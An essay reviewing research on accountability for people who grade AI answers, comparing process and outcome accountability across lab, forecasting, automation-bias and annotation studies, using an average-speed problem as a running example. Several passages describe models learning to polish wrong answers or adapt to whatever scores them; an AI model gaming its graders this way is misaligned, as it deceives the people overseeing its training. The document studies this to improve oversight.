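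What the form asks for may matter more than the order. "Explain your choice" invites arguments for the leading answer, but a grader asked for the total time of the trip has to calculate it, whichever answer is leading, and can't just praise the headings. The best time to ask is before the form shows the answers, so that the grader commits to a calculation first. This works only for questions the grader can solve. For others, such as a question in advanced physics, the form could ask the grader to name the step they are least sure about in each answer, though a grader who prefers one answer may judge it less strictly.

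### The same grader or a new one

When somebody disputes a verdict, the developer can return it to the same grader or give it to a new one, who has no earlier verdict to protect. With the invented numbers in the table's first row, a committed grader who started out wrong has a 75% chance of still being wrong after a second look (45 out of 60), while a new grader has a 34% chance of ending up wrong.

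Staw recommended changing who is in charge after a failure, and some evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989) studied a working organization and found conditional support for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones. Boulding and colleagues also found that separating the decisions helped. But *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, FORRT's atlas entry on Staw's original experiment, lists a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on this question, with mixed results.

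A new grader has no earlier verdict to defend, but they see the same headings and may form the same first impression that led to the old verdict. If they read the old verdict and comment first, they may also distort the evidence toward that verdict, much as the auditors who knew the partner's view did. It is therefore safer to hide the first verdict until the new grader has given their own.

A new grader will also sometimes overturn a verdict that was right. In the same example, 34 out of 100 new graders would be wrong even if the first grader had correctly chosen 40. So a developer shouldn't automatically prefer the second verdict. If the two verdicts differ, somebody should solve the problem.

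### Testing whether a challenge helps

The participants in these experiments weren't grading AI answers, and investing more money in a supermarket plan is quite different from standing by a verdict on a speed problem. Developers could get direct evidence fairly easily by challenging graders' verdicts on questions with known answers. They would have to challenge correct verdicts as well as wrong ones and count how often graders change their verdict in each case.

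If graders rarely switch, whether their first verdict was right or wrong, they are probably bolstering. If they switch about equally often in both cases, they are probably giving in to the reviewer, which makes their revised verdicts no more trustworthy than the first ones. A challenge is useful if graders abandon wrong verdicts much more often than correct ones. Some challenges should contain specific evidence, such as the 3 hours, and others only a request to reconsider, because graders may respond well to one kind and badly to the other.

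The penalty for admitting a mistake should matter too. In a 1992 study, easing people's worries about justifying themselves reduced further investment. In a 1979 study, further investment was higher when jobs were insecure and the board was hostile. A developer who counts every revised verdict as an error on the grader's record gives that grader a reason to defend 45. If revisions made within a day or two don't count as errors, a grader who finally does the divisions can correct the verdict without penalty. But graders may then submit careless first verdicts and wait for someone to object.

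## Justifying the method instead of the result: when accountability helps or does nothing

Many researchers recommend process accountability over outcome accountability. A developer who follows this advice evaluates graders on their reasoning rather than on whether their verdicts match known answers.

There are sensible arguments for holding people accountable for their method instead of their result. A good judgment can turn out badly through bad luck, and the fear of being blamed for it may be stressful enough to make people think less clearly. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who published an early comparison of the two kinds of accountability in 1996, added that outcome accountability gives people no guidance on how to improve, and likened it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

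Their own results only partly support the advice. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, note that process accountability did not make people's judgments more accurate overall. In one experiment it improved calibration, meaning people's stated probabilities were closer to how often they were right. In the other it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true than to things that don't. Process accountability also made people use irrelevant information more often, much as accountable students did in the dilution experiment.

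Better calibration would still be useful in grading. If graders who say they are 60% sure are right about 60% of the time, the developer knows which verdicts to check again.

### Learning what makes a phone popular

The best-known evidence for process accountability comes from multiple-cue tasks, in which people predict a number from several features, or cues. A hidden rule connects the cues to the number, and people can gradually learn it because they see the correct number after each prediction.

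De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, report three such studies. In the first, which de Langhe also describes in his dissertation, *Contingencies*, 131 undergraduates predicted the popularity of phones for elderly people on a scale from 0 to 8. There were eight possible phones, which differed in color, shape and number of buttons, and each student made 120 predictions.

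For some students, every feature added a fixed amount:

popularity = 1 + 3a + 2b + c

Here a, b and c are 1 if the phone has the preferred version of a feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers also added random noise. A phone with the features worth 3 and 1, but not the one worth 2, has a popularity of about 5.

The other students had to learn a harder rule. The researchers took the result of the first formula, s, and calculated

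popularity = 7 − ⅔ × (s − 4)²

Under this rule, whether a feature raises or lowers a phone's popularity depends on the phone's other features. Adding the feature worth 3 raises popularity from 1 to 7 if the phone has neither of the other two, but lowers it from 7 to 1 if the phone has both.

The process-accountable students expected to be interviewed about their strategy and evaluated only on how well they justified it. The researchers told the outcome-accountable students that only their accuracy counted. All of them signed a form that let the researchers share their evaluation with other participants and instructors.

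With the additive rule, students held accountable for their process made smaller errors than students held accountable for their outcomes. De Langhe's regression figures imply average errors of about 1.27 and 1.47 points respectively, a gap of roughly 0.65 standard deviations. With the harder rule, the average error was about 2.35 points, and the type of accountability made no detectable difference.

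De Langhe and his coauthors explain this by distinguishing two ways of learning. People can work out how much each feature counts, or they can compare new phones with ones they remember. The researchers argue that process accountability encourages people to weigh the features, which works when the features' effects add up but not when they depend on each other.

Judging an AI answer by its features is probably closer to the harder rule. Whether a formula is a good or bad sign depends on whether it suits the question, and the average of two speeds in the 45 km/h answer does not. So even if the phone result is reliable, it gives little reason to expect process accountability to help graders with polished mistakes.

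### Toxic bugs

The phone study had no group without accountability, so it can't show whether process accountability helped or outcome accountability did harm. Hoffmann and colleagues did include a group that didn't have to justify its judgments, and compared it with one that did.

Their participants learned to estimate the toxicity of drawn bugs, from 0 to 50, based on the length of the legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots. They judged 250 bugs and saw the correct value after each one. For 20 of them, chosen at random, the justification group had to explain their estimate so that another person could reproduce it. The closer that person came to the estimate, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. Afterwards, everyone judged 15 new bugs four times each without feedback or justification.

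In the first experiment, the effect of each feature depended on the others, while in the second the effects were additive. The first experiment also included a group that broke each of the 20 estimates down into the contributions of the four features, to check whether putting a judgment into words has an effect of its own.

| Rule | Group | People | Average error on new bugs | Share who seemed to weigh the features |
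|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features interact | Justified judgments | 49 | 6.2 | 49% |
| | Broke judgments down | 47 | 5.7 | 36% |
| | Neither | 48 | 5.5 | 44% |
| Features add up | Justified judgments | 55 | 6.2 | 78% |
| | Neither | 55 | 5.8 | 87% |

Justification did not improve accuracy under either rule. The researchers had expected it to help when the features add up, but under that rule, the data were about 11 times as likely if justification made no difference as if it improved accuracy. Justification also didn't lead more people to weigh the features.

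Justifying a judgment made people slightly less confident in it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but not more accurate. The quality of their written reasons was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with correlations of −0.03 and −0.16. Most of the reasons referred to superficial characteristics of the bugs.

This makes it hard for a reviewer to identify the best graders from their comments. But comments on questions like the average-speed problem should be more informative if the reviewer looks for the calculation and not for good prose, because "120 km took 3 hours" is easy to write and check, while it is hard to put into words how much a bug's antennae matter.

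### The phones again

*Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's 2021 dissertation, repeated one of the phone studies with students from the same university's participant pool. De Langhe reviewed the materials. The phones had four features, and the additive rule determined their popularity.

Students held accountable for their process were again more accurate on average and described their thinking as more analytical, but both effects were about half as large as in the original study. The uncertainty was wide enough to include both the original effect and no effect.

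On the thinking-style questionnaire, Sluga's process-accountable students scored almost exactly the same as those in the original study, but the outcome-accountable students scored noticeably higher than their counterparts. The original advantage may therefore have come partly from an outcome-accountable group that happened to think less analytically than usual, which would help explain why Sluga found a smaller difference.

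The dissertation also tested whether process accountability improves calibration, as it had in 1996, and found no evidence that it does.

In a second version of the task, two of the four features had no effect on popularity. If process accountability makes people take irrelevant details more seriously, its advantage should have shrunk or reversed in this version. Sluga found no clear sign of that, but these students saw the correct popularity after most predictions and could learn that a feature was useless. The students who read about Robert's tennis never found out his grades. Graders are usually in the same position as Robert's readers, because nobody tells them after each verdict whether the answer was correct.

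### Why the results might differ

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability makes people perform worse and process accountability has little effect. That would explain why process accountability looks better than outcome accountability but no better than no accountability. The 1996 experiments fit this pattern.

Two things count against it. In experiments in the early 1990s, Robert Ashton found that having to justify judgments improved accuracy compared with a control group. Hoffmann and colleagues also paid everyone for accuracy on every bug, so even their "unaccountable" group had some outcome accountability, although nobody would question them about their results.

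The pressure to justify may also have been too weak. The people judging bugs explained only 20 of 250 judgments, in writing, to a stranger they would never meet. The students in the phone study expected an interview and knew that others might see their evaluation. A grader who types comments for an unknown reviewer is more like the people judging bugs.

Chance could account for much of the rest. In the additive bug task, the justification group's average error was 0.4 points larger, with a margin of error of about 0.7, so the true effect could be anything from an improvement of 0.3 points to a worsening of 1.1. An improvement as large as in the first phone study would be about 1.2 points, which these results make very unlikely. But they don't rule out a small benefit, and neither does Sluga's replication.

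The best reading of these experiments is probably that process accountability makes judgments slightly more accurate when the features combine additively, and doesn't help otherwise. People recommend it with more confidence than this evidence justifies.

### Ten months of forecasting

Laboratory tasks last an hour or so, and the researchers know the rule. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants were mostly well-educated Americans who had volunteered through sources such as professional societies and science blogs. They could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and update their forecasts as often as they liked.

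Everyone in the main experiment first took 90 minutes of training in good forecasting, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of accountability. They judged the outcome group only on accuracy, the process group only on how its members made their forecasts, and the hybrid group equally on both.

Half of the process score rewarded habits associated with accuracy in earlier years: updating forecasts often, including links in written explanations, clicking on relevant news stories and writing comments. For the other half, an average of about 11 trained forecasters rated each explanation on how useful it was and how well it applied the training.

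The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If a forecaster gives 75% to the correct one of two options, the score is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A perfect forecast scores 0, an even split between two options scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 2. The table shows the scores for each group's averaged forecasts and how often an explanation led a rater to update their own forecast.

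| Accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) | Explanations that changed a rater's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate. Its lead over the process group was modest, about the same as the difference between giving the correct option a 63% probability and giving it 59%. The two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, and the gap grew over the season. In the individual forecasts, the gap was smaller and less certain, and the hybrid group did as well as the outcome group.

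Process-accountable forecasters were the least accurate group, but they wrote the most persuasive explanations. Those explanations weren't more helpful, since raters who changed their forecasts gained about as much accuracy from them as from the outcome group's.

Across all three groups, forecasters who reported using the training more were more accurate, and the process group had an extra reason to use it. Even so, the process score seems to have rewarded good habits without producing all of their benefits. One plausible explanation is that in earlier years people looked up news because they wanted to be right, while some process-accountable forecasters did it for the score. Developers who reward graders for detailed comments or time spent on each answer could have the same problem.

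Chang and colleagues also report that a group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.41. But they warn that this group wasn't well matched to the others, because it had no training and received no feedback on its forecasts. Training made little difference when they tested it separately, but the lack of feedback could explain part of the gap.

Feedback also limits how far the tournament's results apply to grading. Outcome-accountable forecasters received a new accuracy score about three times a month and could learn from it. A developer who wants the same benefit would have to tell graders how they did on questions with known answers, not just use those questions to decide whom to keep. Asking graders for their reasons as well looks reasonable, since combining the two kinds of accountability reduced forecasters' accuracy little or not at all.

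### A meta-analysis of unlike tasks

A meta-analysis supports the idea that process accountability works better for simple tasks and outcome accountability for complex ones. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) combined nine experiments with 1,080 people. Overall, outcome accountability was ahead by only 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. But it was better by 0.48 standard deviations in complex tasks, while process accountability was better by 0.96 in simple ones.

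Relying on these figures would be unwise. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated the complexity of each task, and they classed predicting the popularity of phones as complex, with the same score as the forecasting tournament. But De Langhe and his coauthors treat the additive version of the phone task as their simple one, and process accountability helped on that version. The meta-analysis also lists groups of 207 and 215 people for both the tournament and an unrelated computer simulation. If that mistake carried into the calculations, they gave the simulation far too much weight.

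Even without these problems, the experiments' results vary too much for an average to mean much. Chance can't explain about 96% of the variation between them, and the figure is still 92% among complex tasks and 84% among simple ones. Negotiating a contract, inventing products and forecasting wars may have little in common.

### When accountability can correct an error

Simonson and Nye proposed a more useful distinction in 1992. Accountability can correct an error if people can anticipate which response will seem more rational to others, or if thinking more carefully would reveal the right response. If neither is true, trying harder probably won't help.

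Some of the early successes fit the idea that accountability helps by making people think more thoroughly. The 1987 personality-test experiment, *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, also included people who saw the evidence before learning that they would have to justify their predictions. They predicted less accurately than people who knew from the start. Thinking more thoroughly seems to have helped most while people were still taking in the evidence.

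The dilution experiment also fits, as a case where accountability failed to help. Thinking more thoroughly led students to find meaning in trivia, and using every detail probably seemed rational. The attraction effect is harder to fit, because people can easily anticipate that choosing the option that beats a decoy will seem rational to others, even when it isn't the right choice.

When a grader compares the polished answer of 45 km/h with the plain answer of 40, anticipating the reviewer's reaction helps only if the grader can guess that the reviewer will prefer 40. A grader who hasn't done the divisions has no reason to guess that, but may be able to anticipate the reviewer's question. If the reviewer always asks, "How did you check the number?", even a grader who still believes 45 is right won't think that praising the answer's structure is a good reply.

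Careful thought can reveal the right answer here, depending on what the grader thinks about. A grader could check the polished answer line by line, confirm that 30 and 60 make 90 and that half of 90 is 45, and approve it with more confidence than before. The mistake is in the choice of formula, and the grader will find it only by going back to the trip and working out how long it took. "Solve the problem yourself first" is therefore better advice than "read the answer carefully".

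With a question in advanced physics that the grader can't solve, neither of Simonson and Nye's conditions holds.

Process accountability may even make people more susceptible to biases from how information is presented. *Taking the Blinders Off*, a 2021 conference paper, reports that managers who had to justify their process in a forecasting and investment task became susceptible to these biases because they focused too narrowly. Reminding managers of the broader reason for the task reduced this problem. A developer could try telling graders that the purpose of their work is to catch wrong answers before a model learns to produce more of them.

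This is the closest the research on process accountability comes to polish, but it needs replication, and it involves an investment decision rather than a judgment about whether an answer is correct. It does fit Sluga's qualification, drawn from the literature, that process accountability does worse than outcome accountability when it ties people to a standard that doesn't suit the task. Checking whether an answer "explains each step" would be such a standard for the average-speed problem, because the wrong answer meets it better than the right one.

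### What this means for the older experiments

Research on process and outcome accountability has almost no independent replications, according to Sluga. Among the few that exist, Sluga's found about half of the original effect, and an attempt to replicate the 1992 investment experiment failed. Journals also tend to prefer positive results, so the published effects of accountability are probably larger than the real ones, whether it reduces a bias or strengthens it.

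Evidence from real workplaces is scarce too. People often recommend accountability to reduce discrimination, but *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) notes that no field experiment had tested whether it does so at work.

Claims that accountability amplifies a bias are especially hard to establish with small samples, because they compare two differences. Researchers have to measure the bias in accountable people, measure it again in unaccountable people, and subtract one from the other. With n people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the result, in standard deviations, is about

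2 / √n

The 1989 dilution experiment had 20 students per group, so its standard error was about 0.45 standard deviations. An effect has to be roughly twice its standard error to be statistically significant, or about 0.9 standard deviations here. If accountability increases dilution by 0.3, an experiment of this size can detect the increase only when chance makes it look at least three times as large. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 350 people per group.

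So the older experiments are better evidence that accountability can amplify a bias than of the size of the effect. The evidence for the attraction effect is somewhat stronger, because Simonson's main study was larger and later experiments had results in the same direction. Most of the failed replications compared process with outcome accountability rather than testing whether accountability strengthens dilution or conformity, so they don't show that accountability is harmless or useless. Some favorable findings, such as Mero and Motowidlo's on performance ratings, are also old and need a larger replication as much as the unfavorable ones do.

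AI developers could run much stronger tests than most psychologists can. A single grader may judge hundreds of answers, so researchers can show each grader some wrong answers in polished form and others in plain form, then measure how much polish sways that grader. Then only accountability has to differ between graders, and the experiment needs far fewer people for the same precision.

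## Tests of justification on people who check machine output

Grading is a form of checking, in which a machine proposes something and a person decides whether to accept it. Researchers have studied this in simulated cockpits since the 1990s, and more recently with people who get advice from AI models. Checkers can err by accepting wrong output or by rejecting correct output. If an experiment counts only wrong acceptances, people who have become more suspicious of all output can appear to have better judgment.

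### Errors in a simulated cockpit

The best-known test of accountability in this kind of work is *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). It is part of a series of flight-simulation experiments that Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. In one of the experiments, half of the 80 students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the map and gauges were always correct.

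Missing an event because the aid didn't announce it is an error of omission. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. Following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it, is an error of commission. Students with the aid did this for an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The aid still helped overall, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 events and students without it to about 84.

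A grader who approves 45 km/h in the average-speed problem makes something like an error of commission, because the evidence against that answer is on the screen.

Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). Accountability was therefore a natural remedy to try. In the 2000 experiment, people who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Both are closer to outcome accountability than to process accountability, so the result agrees with the forecasting tournament rather than with the usual advice to judge people on their method.

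For graders, this is the most encouraging result in the research on accountability. But the students could check an instruction by glancing at reliable gauges. The average-speed problem is nearly that easy to check, but a question in advanced physics isn't. The aid's messages were also short and plain, so polished writing didn't cause the errors.

Telling people to check does not seem to be enough. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who were told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Students who were told they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not reliably fewer. Putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member. Only explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them helped, lowering the average to 2.59, but it did not reduce omissions.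 Adding "always check the answer" to the guidelines may therefore do little, while a warning that a formula can be calculated correctly and still be the wrong formula might do more.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two accountability experiments with automation: the 2000 experiment and one from 2017, which also reported fewer errors. Wilkins missed a less favorable experiment with professional pilots. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance on simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The experimenters' instructions may have added little because pilots, like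 the auditors in the dilution experiments, are already held to account by their profession.

In Wilkins's own small experiment, 20 people expected an interview after playing a computer simulation with an automated partner, and 20 believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores. However, they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was the check on whether the manipulation had worked. The game also involved cooperating with a machine rather than catching its mistakes.

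### When somebody can see how often people follow the AI

Two recent experiments tested how people behave when they know that somebody will see how much they rely on AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labor market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each choice, they saw the recommendation of an AI model that was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it if it differed from their own answer.

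A hiring specialist then scored the freelancers, who could expect a good score to improve their chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each freelancer had been and, for some of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The freelancers all knew what the specialist would see about them, and that the specialist had been told to favor whoever would be most accurate if they repeated the task with the same AI.

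Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, used the same task with 220 people who could win $5 if their final answer about a randomly chosen image was right. Everyone had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won. Half also expected the caller to review how often they had used the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

| Group | Right before seeing the advice | Switched when the AI disagreed | Right in the end |
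|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, AI use private | 55.3% | 64.0% | 79.1% |
| Freelancers, AI use visible | 56.1% | 56.0% | 76.4% |
| Video call, no review of AI use | 46.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Video call with review of AI use | 47.3% | 71.8% | 78.2% |

In both experiments, people who expected somebody to see their AI use followed the AI less and got fewer images right. The freelancers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no better.

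The averages suggest that freelancers whose AI use was visible did not become more selective by refusing mainly the AI's wrong recommendations. Per 100 images, freelancers whose AI use was private switched 30.5 times and gained 23.8 right answers. If every switch had been to a right answer, they would have gained 30.5. Each switch to a wrong recommendation lowers that gain by one if the freelancer's own answer was also wrong, and by two if it was right. So between 3.4 and 6.7 of the switches must have been to wrong recommendations. Freelancers whose AI use was visible switched 26.2 times and gained 20.3 right answers, which gives a range of 3.0 to 5.9. Switches to wrong recommendations were therefore 11 to 22% of all switches in the private group and 11 to 23% in the visible one.

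Almog reached a similar conclusion with a simulation. Canceling 14% of the private group's switches at random reduced its gain to 20.4 right answers, almost exactly the visible group's. So freelancers who thought the specialist would see their AI use seem to have refused recommendations roughly at random, whether right or wrong. If the ranges above are correct, they passed up between 3.5 and 8 right recommendations for every wrong one they avoided.

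### Why they refused good advice

The freelancers expected reliance on AI to count against them, and they may have been right. Almog later had some of them score each other's profiles, and paid them partly for picking an accurate partner. Each additional percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, while each additional percentage point of switching to the AI lowered it by 0.36 points.

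An evaluator who scores this way creates an odd incentive. Switching to the AI's answer is worth it only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 36 percentage points. If the AI has an 85% chance of being right, a freelancer should keep any answer that they are more than

85 − 36 = 49%

sure of. Somebody who only wanted to be right would switch unless they were more than 85% sure. (The real figures are probably lower, because an AI that disagrees with a fairly confident person is right less often than usual.)

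This looks like conformity to an audience whose views people have guessed. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla make the related argument that managers may decide less well when they try to anticipate what a third party prefers. Reassurance didn't help the freelancers. Among those whose AI use was visible, some also read that the specialist already knew about their strong track record, and they behaved just like the rest.

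Nobody in these two experiments had to justify anything. The specialist saw two percentages and no individual decisions, and people on the video call only had to listen. Somebody who could explain a switch ("this one was too blurry for me, and the AI is good at blurry images") might have had less reason to avoid it. These experiments test the effect of expecting to be evaluated, which Sedikides and colleagues found was the part of accountability that made the difference when students graded their own essays. In the video-call experiment, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review said the call made them uncomfortable, compared with 27 of the other 110.

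That experiment also found a much larger effect among non-white participants and none among white ones. The analysis was exploratory, and the larger experiment with freelancers found no such difference, so the difference may well be due to chance.

### What indiscriminate caution would do to grading

Approving an AI answer is a lot like following AI advice, so if accountable graders reacted like the freelancers, they would approve fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

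The hasty graders in the earlier example approve 70% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. If accountability lowers both rates by 14%, as it lowered the freelancers' switching, they approve about 60% and 39%. Fewer wrong answers pass, but the gap between the two rates shrinks from 25 percentage points to 21.5, so training a model on these verdicts rewards correct answers less strongly.

Graders could become too quick to reject answers if their reviewer looks at summary figures. A grader who approves 95% of answers looks lazy, even if 95% of the answers are correct, and the easiest way to look discerning is to reject a few more without checking them. This caution can't help when graders choose between two answers, because rejecting one means accepting the other.

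Indiscriminate caution helps only when the grader's own judgment is better than the machine's. In the video-call experiment, Almog estimates that people replaced recommendations that were right 85% of the time with answers of their own that were right about 25% of the time. If the AI had been right 10% of the time, the same reluctance to follow it would have made them more accurate. An experiment can therefore find that accountability improves or reduces accuracy depending on how good the AI is, even if people behave identically.

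### Responsibility, rewards and effort

Kupfer et al. (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested the effect of responsibility, which is close to accountability, on people who chose job candidates with the help of an AI system. They told one group that it was responsible for the decision and warned another that the system could make errors. In the first task, the responsible group spent an average of 55 seconds on the more detailed information, compared with 48 seconds in the control group and 74 in the warned group. Each group had only about 30 people, and individuals varied a lot, so these differences are rough. But they are consistent with the flight simulation, where a warning about specific errors had more effect than an instruction to be careful.

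As Wilkins points out, responsibility also differs from accountability. A person can be responsible for a decision that nobody will ever ask about.

Paying people to be right seems to work better than telling them they are responsible. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 people, incentive schemes significantly reduced how often people followed AI advice when they shouldn't have, and improved their decisions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found a more limited benefit in five experiments. Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. People gave wrong answers instead, and were more confident. When they earned money for accuracy, they asked for advice less, got more answers right and said "I don't know" somewhat more often, though still far less often than people who had no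 AI.

Even graders with a reason to click "can't tell" may not do so often, because a fluent answer seems to make people feel able to judge it.

The effort a form requires can also reduce accuracy. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which people reviewed AI suggestions and flagged the wrong ones. When they also had to type in the correct value for each error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many grading forms could have this problem. If only rejections require a comment, approving an answer is quicker. In the average-speed problem, a grader who vaguely suspects that 45 km/h is wrong might approve it to avoid explaining why. Asking for a comment with every verdict removes this difference, though praising an answer's headings still takes less effort than finding its mistake.

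Hiring experts somewhat reduces the errors people make when the AI is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants used AI suggestions to make decisions about tutoring. When people saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, the tutors decided wrongly 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Accountability might reduce the tutors' remaining errors, but the study didn't test this because nobody had to justify a decision.

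### Requiring reasons from annotators

Companies that build search engines and AI models have long paid people to label data, and some require a reason for each label. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) was an influential early test of this requirement. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated how relevant web pages were to a search. Some also had to copy a short passage from the page to support each rating. Across about 10,000 ratings, requiring a passage made the ratings more reliable, and it added hardly any time once workers were used to the task.

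That is a good result for very little money, but accountability may not be the cause. A worker who must copy a passage has to search for it, and so reads the page more closely, even if nobody looks at the copied text. The requirement can also screen out careless workers, who either leave for an easier job or submit passages that show their carelessness. Accountability contributes only if workers do better because they expect somebody to read and judge their reasons.

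Screening alone can produce a large gain. Imagine that 80 of 100 workers read the pages and are right 85% of the time, while the other 20 click at random and are right half the time. Together they are right

(80 × 85 + 20 × 50) / 100 = 78%

of the time. If the requirement drives away all 20 random clickers, accuracy rises to 85%, although nobody has become a better judge.

Screening doesn't make the remaining graders less swayed by polish, though, and can make the effect of polish look worse. People who click at random approve a polished wrong answer half the time. If those who read the answers approve it 60% of the time and the whole group approves it 58% of the time, removing the random clickers raises the group's rate to 60%. A developer could see overall accuracy improve and conclude that written reasons protect against polished mistakes when they don't.

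Few people leave laboratory experiments halfway through, so their results give a hint about which explanation matters most. In the bug experiments, explaining some of their judgments didn't make people more accurate, and writing reasons anonymously did little to restrain students who graded their own essays. These results suggest that much of the benefit in online labor markets comes from screening or closer reading. But estimating a bug's toxicity doesn't involve reading, so the bug experiments can't rule out closer reading as the main cause.

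Researchers studying AI output still require people to explain their judgments, but they have not settled whether this improves those judgments. PrivacyAlign, for example, used the required explanations for screening and cannot show their effect on judgment because it had no comparison group that gave no reasons.

To separate the three causes, researchers could randomly assign workers to three groups after they accept the job, and count everyone who quits. One group would give no reasons, another would write reasons that the software deletes in front of them, and a third would write reasons for a named reviewer. A difference between the first two groups would come from closer reading or thinking, and a difference between the last two would come from accountability.

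Copying a passage is also less useful for grading than for search. A passage that answers a search is good evidence that the web page containing it is relevant, but an AI answer can contain many passages that seem to support it and still be wrong. A grader who picks 45 km/h can copy the formula, the substitution or the conclusion from the polished answer, which does not include the decisive fact that the trip took 3 hours.

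In 2016, a grader had to read or at least skim the page to find a supporting passage. Now a grader can have a chatbot find the passage and write the reason, as some of OpenAI's contractors have apparently done. A specific, well-written reason is therefore weaker evidence than it was then that a person read the answer.

### AI judges that explain their verdicts

Developers also use AI models as judges, and often ask them to explain a verdict before giving it, which can make the verdicts much more accurate. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 comparisons of answers to math questions when it used a standard prompt. It misjudged 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself first, and 3 when it received its own separately written solution as a reference. Current models are far better at math, but the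 reason for the improvement still applies. A language model produces its verdict from the text before it, so working that it has already written can change the verdict. The model faced no later interview and had no reputation at stake, so the result is evidence for writing out the solution and not for accountability. Training can create a similar pressure, since some models learn to adapt to whatever scores them, but that pressure comes from the training and not from the request for reasons. Results from AI judges therefore can't show how a human grader would react to a reviewer.

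### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies both whether people must justify their verdicts and how polished the wrong answers are. The existing evidence comes from experiments that varied one or the other.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is a useful example of the second kind. People received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, in displays of differing richness. With one display, they followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With a richer one, they followed right advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%), although the second difference was too uncertain to count as a detectable effect. Overriding wrong advice 43.8% of the time means following it 56.2% of the time, so people followed right advice more often than wrong advice by

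- 67.8 − 56.2 = 11.6 points with the simpler display, and
- 77.4 − 64.6 = 12.8 points with the richer one.

The richer display made people more likely to accept the machine's output but hardly any better at telling whether it was correct. Freelancers became less likely to accept the output when their AI use was visible, and their ability to spot errors didn't improve either.

These results come from different people doing different tasks, so adding them together doesn't show that accountability would cancel out the effect of polish. Adding them also assumes that accountable people respond to polish as much as everyone else does, which nobody has tested.

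An experiment would have to measure approval of plain and polished answers separately, both when the answers are wrong and when they are right. The invented percentages below illustrate why.

| Graders | Plain wrong | Polished wrong | Plain right | Polished right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Accountable, stricter about everything | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Accountable, checking more | 20% | 25% | 75% | 85% |
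| Accountable, catching only plain mistakes | 15% | 50% | 65% | 80% |

Graders in all three accountable rows approve fewer wrong answers overall. In the second row, this is only because they approve fewer answers of every kind. In the third, accountability has the effect developers want. In the last row, graders make fewer mistakes than unaccountable graders, but polish adds 35 points to a wrong answer's chance of approval instead of 15. A developer who counted only errors would be pleased with these graders, but a model trained on their verdicts would learn to polish its wrong answers, for example by adding headings.

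The closest studies don't provide the evidence needed to distinguish these rows. The flight simulation had no polished instructions. The freelancers saw only a category name from the AI. In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, the people who approved so many wrong answers had no reviewer to answer to.

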